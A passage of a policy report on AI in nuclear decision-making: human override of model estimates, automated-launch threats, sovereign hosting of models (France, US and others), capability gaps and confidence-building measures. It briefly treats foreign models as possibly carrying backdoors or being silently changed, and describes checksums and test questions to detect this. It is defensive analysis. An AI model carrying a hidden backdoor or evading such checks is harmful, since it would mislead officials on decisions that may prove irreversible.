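One argument against making rejection easy is that people also reject correct outputs. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 assessments, and an officer rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. Her rejections remove 60 errors and add 90, so the staff would have been more accurate without her. Her veto is still worth having if accepting a wrong assessment does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easy to believe of an assessment that could put missiles on alert, but much less so of a count of trucks at a depot. Override therefore matters most where an output can lead to something irreversible.

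### The case for having no override

Schwartz and Horowitz give a reason why a leader might want people to be unable to override the state's machines, at least for the launch itself. This contrasts with the earlier assumption that a state wants its people to have that ability.

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction. Strategists compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar. The risk of retaliation won't stop the computer from launching unless someone has programmed it to weigh that risk, so a threat that depends on the computer may be more believable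 than one that depends on a frightened human.

The two researchers tested this with British respondents. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he makes only this threat. In the other, he also announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO action. Respondents in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version that the system was switched on.

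The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first version of the text said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later two versions because it might have exaggerated the effect.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
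| Russia seems more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO acts | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for NATO action | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

The public found automated threats more credible. The MPs did not, yet they were less willing to defy them, so credibility does not seem to explain their reluctance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down.

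The result for MPs deserves some caution. Among 117 MPs, nine percentage points is a net change of about ten people. Each MP also read both versions of the threat, in random order, and so could see what the researchers had changed, while members of the public read only one.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". Many people were willing to defy Putin under either version of the threat, with support for NATO action in the first public sample between 42 and 47 per cent.

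The experiment probably differs most from a real crisis in having intelligence agencies confirm Putin's claim. A real government would have to decide whether to believe him without being able to inspect his software. He would do best to announce that he had given up control while secretly keeping it, since he would get the leverage without the risk of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this gives leaders a reason to bluff, but they think a threat may work even if the other side only suspects that it is true.

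Leaders might also automate launch for defence. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system that retaliates without them, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch in either case because of the risk of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust. They recommend more secure second-strike forces and a binding agreement against automated launch, though they admit that compliance would be very hard to verify.

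Such an agreement could still be of some use. A leader who had signed it could not make an automated threat without breaking a public promise. The existing pledges have the same effect, but more weakly. The temptation also applies mainly to launching weapons, since a state gains no obvious leverage by preventing its analysts from correcting a mistaken assessment.

### Twelve minutes before a consultation

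Suppose the leader of state A will meet her advisers at 14:00 to decide whether to raise the alert level of A's missile forces. At 13:48, a model's estimate of the chance that state B will attack within a week rises from 5 to 40 per cent. B has launched nothing. What would A's staff need in order to override the model?

The duty officer has to see the model's estimate before the leader does. If it appears on every screen at once, an adviser may repeat it to the leader before the officer can intervene, and stopping the model then won't undo what she has heard. The software could therefore hold any large change in the estimate for ten minutes before showing it to anyone but the duty officer. That delay would be unacceptable for a launch warning, but an estimate about the coming week can wait.

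The officer then has several jobs to do:

- find out which inputs moved the estimate (2 minutes);
- check that nobody has changed the model and that it still gives its usual answers to a few standard questions (3 minutes);
- have an imagery analyst, who hasn't seen the estimate, look at the original pictures (5 minutes);
- decide what to do with the estimate (1 minute);
- rewrite the briefing (2 minutes).

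These invented times add up to 13 minutes, so one person working through the list would miss the start of the meeting. If a colleague checks the model while the analyst studies the pictures, the work takes ten minutes. In this case, override depends on having three people on shift rather than one.

Suppose they find that most of the increase came from a picture of B's launchers outside their garrison. The analyst confirms that the launchers are there, and the officer knows that B exercises them every year at about this time. She can't rule out an attack, but she has good reason not to rely on the model's estimate of 40 per cent. If the ministry has kept up its own assessments, she can take the one staff wrote that morning without the model and update it to account for the launchers. Otherwise, the model's estimate is the only one she has.

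She should also tell the leader that the model raised its estimate and why the staff disagree, because hiding a warning that might be true would itself be a serious failure. In the thesis experiment, people shifted their own estimates towards the AI's assessment, so the leader will probably judge the evidence better if she hears about the launchers and the annual exercise before she hears "40 per cent".

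The checks may also fail, for example if nobody can work out why the estimate rose or if the model gives strange answers to the standard questions. The officer then needs authority to have operators stop the model in every office, and the staff need to be able to read the day's images and reports themselves. The leader could help by postponing the meeting for an hour, in which time another satellite might pass over B. Since B has launched nothing, an hour's delay would normally do little harm. But a leader who has already heard that the chance of attack is 40 per cent may feel that waiting is too dangerous.

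If B's launchers return to their garrison a week later, that won't prove the officer right, because B might have planned an attack and called it off. Her superiors will have to judge her by what she could have known at 13:58.

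## What sovereign infrastructure means and which states require it

The duty officer in that example could have the model tested, and if necessary stopped in every office, because her ministry controlled the computers it ran on. Sovereign infrastructure means computing, networks, models and staff under a state's own legal and physical control. Hardly any state controls all of these completely, so calling a system sovereign isn't very informative without specifying which parts the state controls and how firmly.

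### Seven layers

It helps to split the term into seven layers that an inspector could check one at a time.

| Layer | What to check | What a foreign party could do through it |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | Where computers store and process the queries and answers | Seize or search the machines |
| Network isolation | Whether any connection leads outside | Read or alter data from a distance |
| Legal jurisdiction | Which governments can give the operator orders | Compel it to disclose data or stop the service |
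| Operating staff | Who has the administrator passwords and the keys to the building | Copy data or sabotage the system from inside |
| Custody of weights | Who holds the model and can replace it | Change the model or withdraw it |
| Origin of the model | Who trained it, and on what | Build in biases, refusals or a backdoor |
| Origin of the chips | Who designs and makes them | Refuse to sell more |

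Laws like the American CLOUD Act reach servers on foreign soil, so the location of data does not by itself determine which country's laws apply to it. Alliancy's *L'Europe veut reprendre la main sur ses supercalculateurs sans lâcher Nvidia* reports a discussion of this at the Forum Teratec, a French computing conference. Christos Datsikas, who works for the EU's joint supercomputing programme, said the important question is who can access the data and under which law. François Pellegrini, a computer scientist at the University of Bordeaux, pointed out that data sent from Paris to Stockholm may pass through Baltimore or Tokyo. An inspector therefore has to check the route as well as both ends, unless the network has no outside connection.

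A foreign party can also do harm much faster through some layers than through others. The operator of a remote service can cut it off in seconds. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips, but the chips it has already delivered will keep working unless it has hidden a flaw in them.

Counting the national layers is a poor way to measure sovereignty. Suppose one system is national in every layer except staff, because a foreign contractor has the administrator password. Another runs a foreign model on foreign chips, but no outsider can reach it. The second has more foreign layers but is probably safer for nuclear work. A better test, suggested at the conference by Thierry Betmont of the French defence company Thales, is to work out at each level what would happen if a dependency disappeared.

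The seven layers also leave out the drivers, libraries and other programs between the chips and the model, which are written by people in many countries. From December 2027 an EU law will require the manufacturers it covers to keep an inventory of at least the software their products directly depend on. Sylvain Mousset, of France's national cybersecurity agency, said the first problem was deciding which open-source programs to audit.

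### Four arrangements

Most of the ways a state could use a language model fit one of four arrangements. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model doesn't publish them.

| Layer | Foreign model reached remotely | Closed foreign model on a national classified network | Foreign open weights on national machines | Nationally trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
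| Data location | Usually abroad | National | National | National |
| Network isolation | None | Yes | If the state wants it | If the state wants it |
| Legal jurisdiction | The supplier's country | National for the machines, foreign for the supplier | National | National |
| Operating staff | The supplier's | National, perhaps with some of the supplier's engineers | National | National |
| Custody of weights | The supplier | The state has a copy, under contract | The state, and anyone else who downloads them | The state or a national company |
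| Origin of the model | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign | National |
| Origin of the chips | The supplier's choice | Foreign for most states | Foreign for most states | Foreign for most states |

Betmont's test shows the differences. Suppose state A's defence ministry uses a model from state C, and C's government suddenly orders its companies to stop dealing with A.

If state A uses a model remotely, it loses access as soon as the supplier cuts it off. If the supplier has installed a closed model on A's classified network, that copy keeps working after the cutoff unless it needs a licence key that the supplier must renew, but A gets no repairs or new versions. If A has downloaded open weights, it keeps them because the developer can't take the file back, though A never had a contract that obliged anyone to help it. If A trained the model at home, it can go on to train a successor as long as it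 has enough chips, data and engineers.

A ministry that relies on open weights will need newer models over the years, and it can't make a foreign developer keep publishing them. Michaël Krajecki used to work for France's defence AI agency and now runs Genci, which provides French researchers with supercomputers. He thinks the supply of open models may be ending. Alliancy's *Genci veut prémunir la recherche contre la vassalisation cognitive* reports that he told the same conference that American companies had first released large open models and then gradually closed them, and that the Chinese were now talking about export restrictions on theirs. He was arguing for European computing, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Meta, however, released a new open-weight model in August 2026.

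The boundary between the last two arrangements is blurred. If a ministry downloads a foreign model and trains it further on its own intelligence reports, only the further training is national. Officials could still honestly call the model national, so analysts have reason to ask where its training started.

The chips are foreign in nearly every case. A state that replaces a rented foreign model with its own can change the other six layers and still depend on the same few chip designers. Bruno Lecointe, of the French computer maker Bull, said at the conference that no other technology could currently compete with graphics processors from the American companies AMD and Nvidia. The US government could restrict sales of these processors even if the companies wanted to sell them.

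### France: being able to carry on alone

France illustrates these distinctions because it wants independence in defence AI but openly buys some of what it needs from Americans. In May 2024 its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which answers directly to the minister. The agency had 105 people at its main site in Brittany by January 2025 and planned to reach 300 in 2026, three-quarters of them in technical jobs.

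Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, defines sovereignty by what his staff can do. In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview on the Ministère des Armées website, he says it is "not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves". He says France should master existing technologies so that it could do the work itself if it lost access to some of them. This is close to one of the tests of override, whether work can continue without the model, applied to a whole country.

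The definition is sensible but hard to check from outside. An inspector can see whether a computer has an internet connection, but nobody can tell whether 300 people could replace a supplier's model until they have to. Being able to replace it could also mean anything from keeping an old model running to training a new one as good as the best. Rondepierre himself says sovereignty can apply at "very low and very high levels".

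He went further on nuclear matters before the defence committee of the lower house of parliament in January 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025) records him saying that sovereignty implies an in-house capability, particularly for AI relating to deterrence. In French debates, deterrence means the nuclear force. The remark suggests that the agency treats nuclear work as a special case, but it was one clause in an opening statement, and he didn't say which software he meant. It could be for submarine sonar, warhead simulation or posture analysis.

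For most other work, Rondepierre is happy to buy. He told the deputies that he has no reason to ask his own teams to build what industry can deliver on time at the right quality and price. The agency sometimes builds alone, sometimes pays a partner to build and sometimes builds with one, because the ministry can't freely share its confidential data with a company.

#### GenIAl

The ministry's most widely used language-model service is GenIAl, a chatbot with tools for translation and summaries. The ministry opened it to staff in December 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 100,000 users. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* explains that GenIAl runs open-weight models in the data centres of the forces' own network directorate, and that the ministry replaces these models regularly.

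GenIAl is therefore national in where its data is kept, who staffs it and who holds the model weights. LeMagIT doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether they are French. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) says that the ministry has emphasised models from the French company Mistral over those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It takes GenIAl as a sign that the French idea of sovereignty depends less on isolation than on controlling the data and the conditions of use. That seems right for a service that mostly does office work, but it doesn't show that the ministry would accept the same arrangement for a model that advises on nuclear forces.

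LeMagIT also reports that the ministry usually allows software from outside Europe for non-sensitive purposes and in the network directorate's own data centres. LeMagIT doesn't cite a rule for this practice.

#### Asgard

France's Ministère des Armées does its classified AI work on a supercomputer called Asgard, whose name is a French acronym that begins with "sovereign architecture". When it announced the contract, the ministry said the machine would have no internet connection and that French citizens cleared for defence secrets would maintain it (Ministère des Armées, 2024). Asgard went into service in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris.

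The contract went to Orange, a French telecoms company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, rather than Atos, a French rival in financial trouble, so the system would not be entirely French. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, implied that Atos's bid was abnormally low, according to Numerama's *« Le plus puissant d'Europe »*. A few months earlier, he had said that France must not depend on other powers for such technology. In Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2024), a deputy asked him whether a mostly American bid would do worrying damage to French sovereignty.

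Choosing Atos would probably not have changed who made the chips, though the deputy's question was fair. Asgard contains more than 1,000 chips, all from Nvidia. The French body that designs nuclear warheads has a supercomputer built by an Atos subsidiary, and it also contains Nvidia chips.

| Layer | Asgard |
|---|---|
| Data location | France |
| Network isolation | No internet connection |
| Legal jurisdiction | French for the operator; HPE and Nvidia answer to American law |
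| Operating staff | Cleared French citizens |
| Custody of weights | French, for models trained or installed there |
| Origin of the model | Depends on the project |
| Origin of the chips | American |

HPE can't read what happens on the machine, and an American court can't make it hand over data it doesn't have. The US government has leverage over Asgard mainly because it could cut off spare parts and newer chips. If Nvidia stopped all sales to France and 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, about 770 of every 1,000 would still work after five years (1,000 × 0.95⁵). The ministry would have time to find another solution, though its models would fall behind those of states that could buy new chips. According to RSIS, the ministry acknowledges this dependence. For now, it relies on strict data security when dealing with foreign companies, and in the long run it aims to use European hardware.

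Asgard's first tasks have little to do with nuclear posture. Journal du Net's *Supercalculateur Asgard* reports that the agency started with electromagnetic signals, such as those from enemy radars and jammers. It also reports that only cleared French military staff can use the machine, though companies such as Helsing and Comand AI have reserved time on it. Presumably the staff run the companies' jobs for them.

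Before Asgard opened, Rondepierre described it as a machine for data classified "secret". France has a higher level, *très secret*, and a government would probably classify its nuclear plans at that level. Asgard, Europe's most powerful classified AI computer, may therefore not be cleared for the most sensitive nuclear work.

#### Mistral and the atomic energy commission

France's defence ministry signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025, for joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that handle both images and text. A broader agreement followed on 16 December. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* says it lasts three years. The agreement gives the armed forces and the ministry's other departments access to Mistral's models, software and engineers.

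Mistral said that its products "will be deployed" within French infrastructure and that this guarantees full control of the data. Many accounts repeat this as a requirement of the agreement. Boursorama's *IA de défense* notes that nobody has disclosed its details, so outsiders can't tell whether this is a binding clause, or whether "French infrastructure" means the ministry's own machines or any data centre in France.

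Mistral is legally French and based in France, but some of its shareholders are foreign. LeMagIT remarks that its main investors could have made it effectively an American company. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion for 11 per cent of the shares. Foreign shareholders can't read the ministry's queries, but they could influence where Mistral spends its money, or sell the company if Paris let them. Rondepierre doesn't want Mistral to become a defence contractor, because that would distract it from the business that makes it useful.

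The agreement also covers several public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), as The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports. The CEA's military applications division designs France's nuclear warheads, but the CEA also studies energy, medicine and computing. The announcement doesn't mention the military division, so the CEA's inclusion doesn't establish that Mistral works on nuclear weapons. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon among the ministry's uses for Mistral's models. None of these is nuclear posture analysis, although a naval planning tool could conceivably come close to it.

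The military applications division does want AI of some kind. France no longer tests nuclear weapons, so the division's Simulation programme uses calculation and laboratory experiments instead. Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program* describes a computer that Eviden, an Atos subsidiary, built for this programme, with 477 nodes based on Nvidia chips. The article quotes a programme director in the division who expects the machine to meet its "HPC and AI needs" (HPC is high-performance computing). A central part of the French nuclear weapons programme therefore uses American chips. But these simulations model the physics of warheads and can't predict what Russia would do if France sent another submarine to sea.

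#### Arcadia

France's clearest attempt to avoid foreign software in command work is Arcadia, a system for directing conventional military operations. The ministry plans to start deploying it at the end of 2027 as an alternative to Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon and NATO. Arcadia will keep its data in large data centres on French territory and in smaller servers aboard ships and vehicles, which can work alone when jamming cuts the link. Boursorama quotes General Fabien Mandon, head of the French armed forces, as saying that mastery of data will be central to sovereignty, that France can't leave it to China or the United States, and that a European solution is needed. That requirement is looser than asking for a French solution, because it would allow a German supplier.

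Arcadia will draw on Artemis IA, a platform that French military intelligence has used since 2023 to combine satellite images, intercepted signals and maps. Threat anticipation would need the same kinds of data. If France ever builds a model to judge whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack, some of the model's inputs may well come from Artemis IA, even if no one classes the platform as nuclear.

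### The United States: domestic models on classified networks

American agencies can keep nearly every layer domestic and still use the strongest models. The Pentagon has put closed models, including its fixed copies of Claude, on its own classified networks. The arrangement is the same as hosting a closed foreign model, except that the supplier is American.

The same hardware can be foreign for one state and domestic for another. StorageNewsletter's *HPE to build “Mission” and “Vision” HPCs for Los Alamos National Laboratory* announces two computers for the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Mission will serve national security work and Vision unclassified research. HPE is building both with Nvidia chips. The same two companies' technology makes Asgard partly American and will make Mission almost entirely American. Even Mission won't be purely national, because Nvidia designs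 its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan.

France has put much of its classified AI training on one machine. The Pentagon uses both its own computer centres and classified areas within commercial clouds, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard new defense*. This gives the Pentagon more capacity and a choice of suppliers, but it also means the American military depends on cloud companies' staff, whom the government has to vet, to operate some of the machines.

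The seven layers show which country controls a system, but not whether the government or a company decides what the model may be used for. The Anthropic dispute exposed this limit, because the Pentagon excluded Claude even though no foreign government controlled it. For a state that buys from domestic companies, who decides the permitted uses may matter more than which country controls the system.

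The appeals court upheld the exclusion power, and the Pentagon could presumably use it against a Chinese developer with far less argument. Because such an exclusion would concern the model's origin, it could apply even to weights downloaded to an isolated American computer, where the developer can see nothing.

### Britain, China, Russia, India and Pakistan

The other states face different choices because they can supply different layers of the infrastructure at home. Their circumstances show what they could do, but not what their rules require.

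Britain has the talent to train its own models, but its best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so a model trained in London could still be subject to American law. If Britain ran a closed American model on its own classified network, it would depend on the United States for new versions but could use the one it had independently. Its position with Trident is similar, since it relies on the United States for the missiles but controls their use.

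China has several developers of strong models, including the four in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, so it has little reason to use a foreign one. It has more trouble getting chips, because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones since 2022. Control over suppliers is less of a worry, because Chinese companies have to cooperate with the security services, and it is hard to imagine one publicly refusing the military's terms, as Anthropic did.

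Russian companies also train language models, though sanctions make it hard for them to buy Western chips. Starting from Chinese open weights could save them much of the computing that training requires. A Russian demand for "sovereign" or "trusted" models may therefore still allow Chinese ones, depending on which layers it covers. A rule that the model must run on Russian servers would allow a Chinese model, while a rule that Russians must have trained it might allow one if further training counts.

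India and Pakistan could both run open-weight models on their own machines at modest cost, and Indian companies have begun to train their own. Pakistan, which buys most of its weapons from China, might prefer a closed Chinese model installed on a Pakistani network. China's intelligence law would matter less in that case than with a rented service, because the supplier would have no queries to hand over, but Pakistan would have to trust the way the supplier had trained the model.

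The nuclear-armed states' promises of human control cover who makes or controls the decision, but they don't address whose computers the advice comes from.

### Bans, purchases and secrecy rules

A report that a state "requires" sovereign AI may refer to a legal ban, a purchase or a secrecy rule. A legal ban forbids a model wherever it runs. In a purchase, the ministry picks one product and can pick another later. Secrecy rules limit where classified information may go, and can keep foreign models out without mentioning them.

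Suppose a French officer wants a foreign company's model to summarise where French missile submarines have been patrolling. The patrol areas are secret, so he may enter them only on a machine cleared for that level, and the company's servers aren't cleared. The same rule would stop him from using a French model on ordinary commercial servers, but he could use a foreign model copied onto a cleared machine if the ministry's security staff approved the software.

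| Measure | Kind | Whom or what it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain | Legal ban | One American supplier, wherever its model runs |
| Asgard's isolation and cleared staff | Secrecy rule | Models on outside computers, and foreign maintenance workers |
| Mistral agreement | Purchase | Nobody, though rivals lose business |
| French designation of defence AI, June 2026 | Special purchasing power | Nobody by itself |

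The last of these is a purchasing measure, although it sounds like a ban. In June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, declared defence AI an essential security interest. She said this raised it to the level of deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Under EU law the designation lets the ministry set aside ordinary purchasing procedures, buy from suppliers it trusts and finish in weeks what used to take months. The ministry also said it must control the dependencies it consents to, which implies that it accepts some.

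None of these French measures mentions models for nuclear posture analysis. Rondepierre's remark about deterrence comes closest, but it is testimony, not a rule. France's general rules on defence and secrecy suggest that it would run such a model only on its own machines. This is a strong inference because the model would need secret data about French forces, and those data can't go anywhere else. There is much less evidence that France would insist on a model trained in France.

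It isn't clear whether the June designation covers posture analysis. The ministry defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force, which would probably include a program that recommends targets. A program that compares two arsenals to show a minister which side is more vulnerable doesn't use force, although its output may influence France's decision to use it.

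## What national control solves and what it leaves

The table rates five risks under each of the four hosting arrangements. If a state required any model whose output feeds nuclear decisions to run on the state's own infrastructure, that rule would forbid only the first arrangement.

| Arrangement | Exposed queries | Silent change | Withdrawal | Unknown training data | Error on rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
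| Foreign model reached remotely | High | High | High | High | High |
| Closed foreign model on a national classified network | Low | Low | Low at first, rising as the model ages | High | High |
| Foreign open weights on national machines | Low | Low | Low at first, rising as the model ages | Usually high | High |
| Nationally trained model | Low | Low | Low while the state can get chips | Medium | High |

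A remote supplier may be able to read the queries staff send to a model, and its government may be able to demand them. A closed model on a classified network sends nothing back, provided the supplier's engineers don't work on the machines. If the ministry uses an open-weight model, the developer need not even know. A nationally trained model is equally private if the ministry runs it, but not if it runs on a national company's commercial servers. None of these arrangements rules out spying, and Wehsener and colleagues point out that the Stuxnet attack reached Iran's centrifuges even though their systems had no outside connection.

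A remote supplier can replace a model overnight without notice. On a classified network it can only offer a new version, which the ministry installs when it chooses. But the ministry may not be free to alter a closed model. Gupta gives the example of India's French-made Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons. Open-weight and national models avoid this restriction, but a ministry's own technicians could still install a new version without telling the duty officer. Staff therefore need checksums and regular test questions to detect changes, even in a model that the state trained.

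A foreign developer can withdraw a remote model within seconds. A local copy keeps running, but the developer may never supply a successor, and a state can train its own only if it has the chips. War can also cut off access to a model. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war. A national data centre is no safer from drones, so a state that relies on one needs a second site.

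**Unknown training data.** Developers of closed models usually keep their training data secret, and moving a model to sovereign infrastructure doesn't change that. Most open-weight developers publish the weights without the data. The European Open Source AI Index criticises Mistral for this and contrasts it with Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers give access to the data. A state that trains its own model can keep a full record of the data it uses. The risk is still medium because a record of a web crawl lists pages, not who wrote them or why, and because a "national" model may have started from foreign weights.

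**Error on rare events.** Moving a model to a state's own computers changes neither the base rate of attacks nor the model's error rates, so its alarms are no more likely to be true. A state can reduce some errors by training a model on its secret archive of a rival's exercises, but no archive contains a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. The state can also do this training with foreign open weights, so it doesn't need a national model.

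Most of the protection comes from running the model on the state's own machines. Training it domestically also gives the state better records and a more secure supply of new versions, but costs much more.

### What the protection costs

A state that gives up remote access to closed models may have to accept weaker ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The scores below, from November 2026, come from its pages *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, and *GPT-6 Astra*. Both use version 5.0.1 of the index, the version given on the Japanese edition of the GPT-6 Astra page.

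| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI (China) | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | Open | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Open | 26 |

OpenAI has already replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version, so the best closed model is at least 11 points ahead of the best open one. If a Western ministry also refused Chinese weights, the score of the best model it could use would fall from 46 to 31, a bigger drop than from switching from GPT-6 Astra to Kimi. If a French ministry insisted on a French model, the score would fall to 26.

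The gap between the best open models and the leader depends a good deal on the date and the tests. On older versions of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 6 points behind the leader in April, and its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put Kimi K3 3 points behind in July.

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead, and its capabilities index showed that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer delays of about seven months for visual and spatial reasoning, tested with photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months for cyber work. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models*, puts the delay at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public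 ones, which suggests that public tests understate the gap.

A delay of four to ten months is a fairly weak objection for nuclear work. The index tests coding, physics, office work and factual knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well a model understands a rival's intentions. A ministry that would have trusted the best closed model in January has little reason to reject an equally good open one in October. The objection to requiring a nationally trained model is stronger, especially in a state with no developer as good as Mistral. Response time could matter too. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* reports that Mistral Large 4 took 20 minutes and cost $2.06 per index task at its higher setting. The index tasks are long, but a duty officer with 12 minutes before a meeting could not wait for one to finish.

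Any nuclear-armed state can afford to run a large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, so 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy. Asgard has more than 1,000 chips. But the ministry has to buy enough capacity for a crisis. If it normally handles 200 queries a night but must be able to handle 3,000, 93 per cent of its capacity is idle on an ordinary night, though staff could use it for testing.

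Training a model is expensive. According to Gupta, South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, and India's national programme has deployed more than 38,000 processors. Both rely on foreign chips. These programmes serve whole economies, so a defence ministry could spend far less, but it would get a weaker model.

Updates are slower on an isolated network because somebody has to approve each one. If the best open weights are four months behind the best closed model at release, and the ministry takes six months to approve them, staff start with a model that is ten months behind. If they keep it for a year, it ends up 22 months behind. One advantage of slow approval is that test results stay valid until the model changes. Slow approval is more dangerous for ordinary software. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks,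 at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. An intruder on an isolated network may find programs that have gone without fixes for months.

A national system also has fewer outside testers. Anyone can examine the public version of GLM-5.3, as Epoch AI did, and report abilities a ministry might not have thought to look for. Once the ministry has trained the model further on secret reports, only people with clearance can test the result. Staff can recover some of the benefit of outside testing by running the public tests on both the original and the modified model. If the answers differ on subjects that the secret training wasn't supposed to affect, the training has had unintended effects.

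### A model that agrees with its owners

An intelligence service that trains a model on its own archive may build its own assumptions into the model. If analysts have labelled a rival's dispersal every October as an exercise, the model will learn to label the next one as an exercise even if it isn't. A service that expects an attack, as the KGB did during Operation RYaN, could train its model to err towards alarm. A closed national system makes such assumptions harder to notice because no outsider sees the model's output.

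Foreign models don't reliably correct this. Gupta argues that a state that imports a model also imports the assumptions of the team that designed it. A foreign model's output may contradict an assessment because its training text reflects another government's views, or because it lacks the secret evidence. Using several foreign models doesn't provide several independent opinions either, since all eight models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark gave almost the same advice about seeking nuclear weapons.

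A service can test whether a foreign model would help. Suppose it collects 40 secret assessments that later proved wrong and whose outcomes never became public, so no developer could have trained on them. The national model, which has learned from earlier files, repeats 30 of the mistakes. If a foreign model repeats 28 of those 30, it adds almost nothing. If it repeats only 10, it is worth using, as long as it doesn't also contradict most of the assessments that were right. The service could run this test with open weights on its own network, so it can use a foreign model without giving up national hosting.

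### Secrecy and reassurance

A state has good security reasons to hide how its models work. A rival that knew which features a model uses to identify launchers could design decoys to fool it. If the rival learned which launchers the model had found, it could move them. Testing methods are sensitive too. Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise thought that helping a rival test its systems properly would make an accidental war less likely, but that sharing too much would help the rival build better systems.

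The same secrecy makes it harder for B to trust A. A former senior US official at the exercise said, "Stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability". Suppose A builds a data centre beside its main command post. B can see the building and its power lines by satellite, but can't tell whether the computers translate documents or could order a launch. If B's planners allow for the possibility of automated launch, they may keep more missiles ready to fire, and A's planners will see that as a threat. This could happen even if A had only moved a chatbot off a foreign company's servers.

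National control also removes a source of public information. Outsiders know a fair amount about how Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified networks because a private company went to court over it. If the Pentagon had built the model itself, a similar dispute would probably have stayed inside the department.

Inspections are the traditional answer to such suspicions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the two sides enforced a treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no instrument can measure whether an officer feels free to reject an estimate. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, also sees no simple way to verify a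 promise that humans will have the final say.

Wehsener and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge methods, a kind of cryptography that might let A prove it had run an agreed program without revealing the program. Even if this worked for very large models, it would cover only the computers that A chose to show.

Until inspection is possible, states can use confidence-building measures, which try to reduce danger through openness and cooperation without setting limits on what either side may have. Fujimoto and Benz think these suit AI better for now, because private companies lead its development, the technology is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Wehsener and colleagues sort the possible measures into four groups:

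- promises to limit AI in particular weapons or command systems;
- shared standards for testing and responsible use;
- hotlines and other channels for use in a crisis;
- education and exchanges of knowledge between officials, scientists and companies.

They place each measure on a scale by the effort it takes. For testing, the scale runs from an American official saying that the United States will follow its own standards to a multilateral agreement enforced by inspectors. The early steps are easy because they commit a state to very little. During the exercise, some participants proposed telling the adversary that their systems were still in development, a claim the adversary would have had no way to check.

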